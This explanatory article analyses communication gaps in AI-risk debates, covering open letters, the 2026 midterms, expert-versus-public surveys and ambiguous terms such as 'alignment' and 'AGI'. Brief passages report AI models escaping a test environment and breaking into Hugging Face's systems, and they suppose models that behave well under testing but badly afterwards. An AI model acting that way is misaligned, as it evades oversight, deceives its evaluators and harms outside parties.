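# Communication gaps among executives, researchers, regulators, critics and the public in debates about AI risk

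## Who takes part in the debate and what counts as a communication gap

The debate about AI risk is the public argument over what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely each harm is, and who should act to prevent it. The possible harms range from biased hiring software and lost jobs to cyberattacks and human extinction. The main participants are AI company executives, researchers, regulators, critics and the general public. Members of these groups often use the same word to mean different things, answer a claim nobody made, attribute an opponent's argument to financial motives, or never hear the argument at all. A communication gap is any such failure, in which a claim from one group either does not reach another group or is understood as a different claim. Disagreement alone is not a communication gap, since people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. A gap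 can also exist between people who sign the same statement but mean different things by it.

### The five groups

Executives decide what a company builds, when it releases a model and how much it spends on safety. They speak to shareholders on investor calls and to legislators in hearings. Lately they have also published essays. In July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta published rival plans for advanced AI within two weeks. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) lists them by date.

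Researchers choose what to study and publish, and those at AI companies also build and test the systems. Researchers report findings in papers and make recommendations in open letters. Regulators, including lawmakers as well as agency officials, write and enforce binding rules. They communicate formally through those rules and through consultations, in which officials ask for comments on a draft.

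Critics include campaigners, journalists, watchdog groups and scholars who oppose what the companies are doing. They decide very little directly, but they choose which harms to publicise and whom to pressure. The public decides through votes and purchases. Between elections, the other groups hear from the public mainly through pollsters, who choose the questions, and sometimes through protests. Qureshi, introducing a June 2026 interview with Jasmine Sun, who follows what she calls "AI populists", notes that Americans angry about AI have mostly protested and voted against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. In a few cases the anger has turned violent, as when someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

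### Overlaps and splits

One person can fill several of these roles. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. These executives and researchers addressed regulators through an open letter, the usual tool of campaigners. Regulators have used open letters too. On 4 September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published one, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), urging AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace.

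Members of each group also disagree with one another, sometimes within a single company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios reported this in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), days after OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

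*A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, sorts the participants by worldview instead of by job, and its camps cut across all five groups. The AI safety camp worries most about advanced systems escaping human control. A second camp, which Justen calls "Bluesky AI", grew out of research on bias and fairness. The "Tech Right" wants faster development and little regulation, while the populist base of President Trump's movement distrusts the technology companies altogether. Justen discloses that a major funder of AI safety work supports the journalism centre where he works, and "Bluesky AI" is not a label that camp's members would obviously choose. His account of splits inside the safety camp is harder to attribute to bias, since it embarrasses his own side. Some people in that camp see Anthropic as a hypocrite that builds what it warns about, while others see it as the careful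 company that may set a standard for the rest.

Party labels predict little about positions on AI policy, as the American right shows. In July 2025 the Tech Right tried to penalise states that regulate AI. Justen recounts that Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley joined Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing the measure, which failed by 99 votes to 1. *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, published in Transformer, traces part of the same rift to quarrels over Iran and immigration, so some alliances in AI policy may have little to do with views on AI. Researchers are also divided. Justen reports that 71% of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry and 20% into universities, whereas the shares were roughly equal in 2011, and that industry staff tend to regard academic doubts about rapid progress as out of touch. Writers who claim that "researchers believe"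 or "the industry wants" something therefore need to name the people they mean so that readers can check the claim.

### From the pause letter to the midterms

Arguments about AI risk reached a mass audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large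 language models. Nine days after the letter was published, Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, rejected the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it.

A one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers, with executives from Microsoft and Google, and records that Meta's leaders had not signed. Companies whose leaders had not signed the pause letter ten weeks earlier were well represented. The most likely reason is that the new statement named a danger without calling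 for any specific action.

The next large appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gave the public a veto, which neither of the 2023 texts had done. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025, and the two names in its headline suggest the range of signers.

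"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by early August. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The public took part in the debate through the US midterm elections of November 2026, though the meaning of the results is open to dispute. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped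 the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded pro-AI campaign groups struggled to win races. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records that the magazine's scorecard rates as favourable to AI. That count means little unless such records were less common among Republicans who kept their seats, and the average Republican in Congress also leaned in favour of data centres.

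In a post-election poll that Mills describes, however, only 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest figure for any issue on the list. Yet when the pollster asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that the voters he heard were angrier about losing control of a fast-changing world than about any one thing AI had done. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so a legislator would be guessing to read a vote against a data centre as a vote against superintelligence or as only a complaint about electricity bills.

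### Five sources of failed engagement

Misreadings of this kind have consequences. In *Why do we need social singularity*, a sociological critique of AI risk scenarios, Jedlička (2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI create coalitions and policy demands under some conditions. Communication between people who hold these interpretations can fail in five ways.

Participants in the debate may attach different meanings to the same words. When Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, promoted the superintelligence statement, he said that experts want to "ban" the technology. In the same press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". An opponent who argues against a ban is responding to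 Tegmark's description, but Russell can fairly reply that he never proposed one.

People in the debate may hold different factual beliefs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they propose a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to transform society roughly as electricity did. People with such different forecasts would recommend different policies even if they cared about the same things.

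They may also agree on the forecast but hold different values, such as how much weight to give present suffering against a future catastrophe, or liberty against security. Or they may have different interests, because they stand to gain or lose money, power or standing from a policy. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to serve the firms those rules are meant to restrain. Amodei rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

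Finally, one group may not communicate with another at all. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, in the release that Hardin issued. Clearer wording cannot resolve his complaint, which is that developers never consulted the public.

One way to distinguish misunderstanding from real disagreement is to ask whether the dispute would survive if each side could state the other's view to the other's satisfaction. A dispute about meanings would end, while disputes over facts, values or interests would continue, though they might look quite different. If the two sides have had no contact, this test can't be applied until they do, and they may then discover a dispute of any of these four kinds.

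The dispute over the pause letter shows that one objection can have several sources. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the cited paper, complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", that the letter neglected "active harms right now", and that its story about AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind it. A precise threshold would have answered the first complaint. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) did not quite supply one, because the institute wrote of models "larger" than GPT-4, which are not necessarily more powerful. The other two complaints concern values and interests, and clarification would not resolve them. The sides also agreed on more than the exchange suggested. In a passage in Fox Business' *Tech experts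 slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Mitchell and her co-authors endorse several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, before condemning its "fearmongering".

Each side judges whether the other has stated its view fairly, so either can spoil the test by never being satisfied. The test also does not show whether a disagreement is about facts, values or interests, because differences in all three can remain after each side has stated the other's view fairly. Telling them apart requires asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they shared a forecast, and whether either would change its position if it had nothing to gain.

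### A worked example: testing models before release

Suppose a legislature considers a bill that bars companies from releasing a new, highly capable AI model until an outside body has tested it. Each source can produce an objection that the bill's supporters mistake for something else.

| Source | Objection | Likely misreading | After both sides pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | An engineer thinks "testing" means official approval of every software update; the drafters meant a check for hacking and bioweapon skills in each new model | She has something to hide | The dispute ends, or shrinks to the wording |
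| Factual beliefs | A researcher expects dangerous models to behave well during the test and badly afterwards | He thinks the models are safe | It survives, and experiments could help settle it |
| Values | A programmer holds that nobody should need the state's permission to publish software, even if the tests work | She does not understand the danger | It survives any experimental result |
| Interests | A small firm cannot afford a delay that its larger rivals can | It does not care about safety | It survives, but public funding of the tests might remove it |
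| No contact | Residents near a planned data centre, whom nobody consulted, vote against the bill's sponsor | They oppose testing | Unknown until somebody asks them |

A single dispute can involve facts, values, interests and meanings. In the July 2026 essays that Axios collected, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release, and Amodei called for mandatory safety tests. Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for spreading powerful AI widely. Axios read these as competing theories of danger, in which Huang and Zuckerberg fear a small group of gatekeepers and Amodei fears capabilities that spread faster than anyone can contain them. On that reading the dispute is about facts and values, but it can just as easily be read as one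 about interests, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Both readings can be true, and showing that a speaker stands to gain does not answer the argument. The dispute also involves meanings. In the same weeks Anthropic stated, as Willison records, that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which makes sense only if others had understood it to want one.

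Even "release" can mean either selling access to a closed model or publishing a model's weights. A company can withdraw or restrict a closed model later, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters far more for open-weight models. Some models are not meant to be released at all. According to OpenAI's disclosure, which Nolan quotes, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". A researcher who objects that the bill would require testing too late for such a model wants more testing than the drafters do, yet she would be counted as an opponent in a tally of supporters and opponents.

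Transformer reported in *A secret AI framework won't work* that the Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing models before release, which followed an executive order of June 2026, had alienated both safety advocates and sceptics of regulation. The two camps can reject the framework for opposite reasons, safety advocates because testing is optional and sceptics because there is any testing at all. An official who only counts the complaints will conclude that nobody wants testing. Transformer qualified its criticism with "based on what we know". While the text stays secret, some objections may concern provisions that the framework does not contain, and neither camp can check.

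## Where the groups' views differ and where they agree

Surveys show officials what people believe about AI more clearly than ballots and complaints do, because researchers can put similar questions to AI experts and to a sample of the public. Comparisons published since 2024 show that the two groups differ widely on the benefits of AI and much less on its harms. They hardly differ on whether governments will regulate AI too little. Executives and regulators barely appear in these surveys.

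### How much good each group expects

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, is the largest American comparison. It surveyed 5,410 US adults, drawn at random from home addresses, in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Experts were people living in the United States who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Forty-seven percent of the experts and 11% of the public felt more excited than concerned. Three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while 24% of the public did and a third were unsure.

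The experts' optimism partly reflects who they are. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Those figures imply that men made up about three-quarters of the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's. People who dislike AI are also presumably less likely to make a career of it.

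The gap appears outside the United States too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 researchers in some 90 countries, carried out in June and July 2024. Of these researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from all over the world and were surveyed a year later than the British public, though the UCL team found no substantial difference between its British respondents and the rest. A bigger worry is that only about 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey.

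For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who work on AI and 212 who do not, mostly Europeans, in 2025. They found that 83% of the public group and 46% of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. The practitioners' figure is hard to reconcile with the UCL survey, in which only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, though the questions differed. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so their percentages are weak evidence about either population, but their results point in the same direction as the others.

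A fourth survey used almost the same question as Pew and found a much smaller gap between experts and the public. It is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The experts' figure nearly matches the one in Pew's survey, but the public's is more than twice as high as Pew's.

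| Survey | Experts' answers | Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Aug–Oct 2024 | Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% | 57% |
| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | Negative effect on society now | 46% | 83% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 42% |

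A swing in public opinion between 2024 and 2026 is an unlikely explanation, since the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 51% in August 2024 and 52% in June 2026. The sample is the more probable cause. In its introduction to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute describes its public group as largely "especially engaged participants in previous research", reweighted to match the US population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it cannot make people who enjoy forecasting studies representative of those who don't.

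### Same risk and benefit, different verdicts

Two people can judge AI differently because they see different risks and benefits or because they weigh the same ones differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. The RWTH Aachen University team surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) and 119 academic experts, mostly in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71, such as AI that "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and how positive it was overall. The scores below run from −100 to +100.

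| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall verdict | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Even the experts' average rating was slightly negative. The list contains many unpleasant scenarios, and Brauner and colleagues advise readers to look at the differences between the groups, not the absolute scores.

The team then estimated how strongly a person's average ratings of risk and benefit predict that person's overall verdict. On the same scale, the results are:

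- Experts: verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

A point of risk counts about a third as much as a point of benefit for experts and about half as much for the public.

Suppose an expert and a member of the public both give AI the maximum score for risk, +100, and a fairly high score for benefit, +50. The expert's predicted verdict is −10.1 − 19.5 + 31.15, or about +1.6. The other person's is −3.6 − 36.1 + 35.15, or about −4.6. They agree about how risky and how useful AI is, but the expert is narrowly in favour and the other person is narrowly against. More information could settle their dispute only if it changed an estimate of risk or benefit.

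Opposite verdicts of this kind are rare under the two equations. If both people score risk and benefit at +50, the expert's verdict is +11.3 and the other person's is +13.5, because the experts' equation starts from a lower baseline. The German public in this study was more negative than the experts on average, mainly because it saw more risk and less benefit. Putting the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's own verdict of −19.7. By this arithmetic, differences in perception matter more than the different weights, which Brauner and colleagues stress.

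The equations are also only a rough guide to how anyone reasons, because they come from comparing people with one another rather than observing one person weigh up a single scenario. The team recruited some of its small expert sample through its own contacts, and fewer than half of the sample called themselves experts or recognised authorities.

In the public sample, people who saw a lot of risk in AI usually saw little benefit (a correlation of −0.64), but this link was much weaker among the experts (−0.30). Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. An expert who calls AI both very dangerous and very valuable is therefore expressing a common view among colleagues, but listeners who expect risky things to have little benefit may think the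 expert is being inconsistent or promoting AI.

### Forecasts of progress

LEAP also measures factual beliefs about where the technology is heading. When the panel began in June 2025, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute found little difference between the expert groups in how fast they expected AI to progress, contrary to the common story that industry staff expect rapid progress and economists do not. It compared each pair of expert groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Groups of around 70 people are too small to reveal slight differences, but a deep split between economists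 and industry staff would probably have shown up.

University and industry experts differ in how much they trust companies with AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. If both results hold, the two groups expect much the same technology but disagree about the firms that build it, and better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement.

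The public expects less AI progress than the experts do. In LEAP's first three rounds of questions, the typical member of the public predicted less progress than the typical expert on 71% of forecasts and more on 21%. For instance, experts thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public thought 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but they expected driverless cars to provide only 8% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 20% for the experts.

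These forecasts give little support to the idea that public anxiety comes from exaggerated beliefs about what AI can do, though the results are mixed. In the Aachen study, the public thought it much more likely than the experts did that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will lose control of it. Pew found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce employment over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. For truck drivers, however, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

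These forecasts go out of date quickly. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked panelists to predict where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between experts and the public grew.

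In the same round, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The three groups' median answers were between three and four hours. METR, which runs the benchmark, published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

### Worries in common

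When the UCL researchers picked the harms AI could cause from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three from the same list a year earlier. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people.

In the Pew survey, the American public and the experts gave similar answers to several questions. Inaccurate information from AI highly concerned 66% of the public and 70% of the experts, and biased decisions highly concerned 55% of each group. About one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections, and 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The two groups disagreed most clearly about job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts.

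About six in ten US adults and 56% of the experts also worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats took that view. McClain and colleagues did not ask people to choose between particular laws, though, so people who want licences for the largest models and people who want stricter privacy rules would give the same answer.

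The Aachen team found a similar pattern, with experts more positive overall than non-experts but both groups ranking the 71 scenarios in much the same order. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.86.

### Only 3% named existential risk

One figure from the UCL survey seems to show that researchers dismiss the gravest warnings about AI. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which the team described as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. O'Donovan and colleagues call this "a corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

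The question asked for each person's single greatest worry, so the number does not measure how probable they think other harms are. A researcher could believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation and still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already happening. No worry came close to a majority. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

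The result also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One respondent whose answer was coded under safety warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) was approaching before anyone was ready. Adding these categories to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit, since an answer could have up to three codes and some answers under alignment concern ordinary errors. Even so, the combined share would be about as large as the share for malicious use.

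The claim that researchers see AI as a normal technology also seems to conflict with the survey's finding that 51% of them thought AGI was inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, so some may have had a modest version of it in mind. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Surveys that ask for probabilities give a different impression. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half answered 5% or more. This is consistent with the UCL result, because many people could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

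O'Donovan and colleagues object to the survey method itself because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. Other critics made related points in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed the existential-risk perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell noticed that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics.

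Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The UCL question cannot show how many do, because each respondent could name only one worry. The complaint about probability questions is also fair, since they direct attention to a danger that some respondents had perhaps never considered.

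For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

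"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or severe damage to institutions, so an expert could expect a catastrophe without fearing extinction. When the same panel chose the three risks that most concerned them, their answers varied widely, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in severity. That gap may be partly because the experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their concerns from the full list.

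### How wording changes the public's answer

In Quinnipiac University Poll's national survey *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This figure can't be compared directly with UCL's 3% for experts, because the Quinnipiac pollsters asked how concerned people were about one named danger, while the UCL team asked for a single worry with no prompt. When the Quinnipiac pollsters made people choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

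Survey answers about the pace of AI also depend on how the question is worded. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

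People who dislike the pace of AI development disagree about the remedy. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% of people wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on another poll that September, said in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner could add Quinnipiac's two groups and accurately say that 77% want restraint, while a company could reply, just as accurately, that 70% did not choose a halt.

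Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys on attitudes to AI to find out how much question design matters. Offering a middle option makes a large difference. Pew's June 2026 question let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. When a Quinnipiac poll in March asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% said more good, almost four times the share who were more excited in Pew's survey. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

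Roser left out polls of people who volunteer for online panels, because the results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. By that standard, LEAP's figures for public opinion are less trustworthy than Pew's.

Wording and samples can even reverse a comparison. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training AI on copyrighted work without consent. In the UCL survey, about 45% of researchers said companies should need explicit permission from creators, compared with 37% of the British public in a separate survey. However, a quarter of that public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers largely removes the difference, leaving the public at roughly 49% and the researchers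 slightly lower.

### Missing executives and regulators

None of these surveys sampled executives as a group. Pew and UCL recruited people who write papers or speak at conferences, and Brauner and colleagues looked for academics. LEAP included 20 people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, but the institute describes its company participants as technical staff. LEAP found that experts expect less progress than company leaders do, but it took the leaders' views from their public statements. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Later that year, the panel's experts gave an average probability of 23% to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The two forecasts are hard to compare because Amodei gave no probability. The experts have since raised their expectations of AI's impact.

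*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a survey of leaders. It compares the views of 330 US adults with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI, 43 of whom were chief executives or founders. The public mainly feared AI getting out of control, while the influential figures talked more about regulation and saw many more benefits.

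However, the two groups had not answered the same questions. The adults entered their hopes and fears on an interactive website. For the people on the list, the researchers marked passages about AI's uses and effects in interviews that *Time* had published. A chief executive who never mentioned losing control may not have been asked about it. The paper's abstract suggests that these figures emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but published interviews cannot establish a motive.

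Executives' public statements can also change faster than new surveys come out. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, noted that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. On this issue, those leaders were closer to most Americans than to President Trump, who opposed slowing down because he feared losing ground to China.

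Data on regulators is just as scarce. Pew surveyed too few experts working in government to report their answers separately, and LEAP's policy specialists come mostly from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. No comparable figures show whether officials share the public's worries.

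## Shared words and probabilities with different meanings

People in this debate use several terms in different senses, including "AGI" (which the UCL survey left undefined), "safety", "alignment", "open source" and "existential risk". A listener who assumes a different sense from the speaker's can take a true statement to mean something false. Even when a risk is given as a number, listeners can disagree about what the number refers to.

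### Five ambiguous terms

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe two meanings of "AI safety" in *What Is AI Safety?*. The broad meaning covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, while the narrow one covers only or mainly research on catastrophes caused by future systems. Auditing hiring software for racial bias, for example, is AI safety research only in the broad sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad sense, partly because the way a field is defined affects whom officials treat as experts. An official who uses the narrow sense when inviting "AI safety experts" to a hearing may unintentionally exclude people who study bias. The broad sense can also mislead, since a government could truthfully announce a large budget for AI safety and spend none of it on keeping advanced systems under control.

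"Alignment" can refer to what a developer wants or to what is good for people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines it as ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Suppose a dictatorship commissions a chatbot to secretly report dissidents, and it does. The chatbot is aligned under the Singapore definition, if the developer's intentions are the ones that matter, but not under Field's.

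*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three ideals called "alignment" and urges researchers to explain them to policymakers, because definitions that sound technical can hide disagreements about values. According to *Public engagement with AI*, a post on a science-communication blog, lay readers tend to take "alignment" to mean making AI good or safe in general, while researchers often mean specific engineering problems. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, recent definitions of "misalignment" cover unauthorised or deceptive behaviour whether or not it causes harm, so a company that reports misalignment in a test may not be reporting any damage.

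Field's survey defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human ...", whatever else they can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AI that surpassed every scientist at research but could not run a shop or manage a building site might meet Field's definition but not OpenAI's. Two people who forecast AGI for different decades may therefore expect the same machines at the same time. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that some researchers use "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably, which carries the ambiguity of "AGI" into discussions of "AI safety".

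People often call a model "open source" when anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also requires permission to use the system for any purpose. A downloadable model whose licence bans military use therefore fits the common usage but not the Initiative's definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids the confusion by calling downloadable models "open-weight" and noting that only some of them are open source. A bill that exempted "open source" models without defining the term could be read as exempting all downloadable models or only those that meet the stricter definition.

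The meaning of "existential risk" varies just as much. The UCL team's definition included any catastrophic harm from advanced AI, while AI Impacts counted only extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic that killed 50 million people, and humanity then recovered, this would be an existential catastrophe only under the UCL team's definition.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

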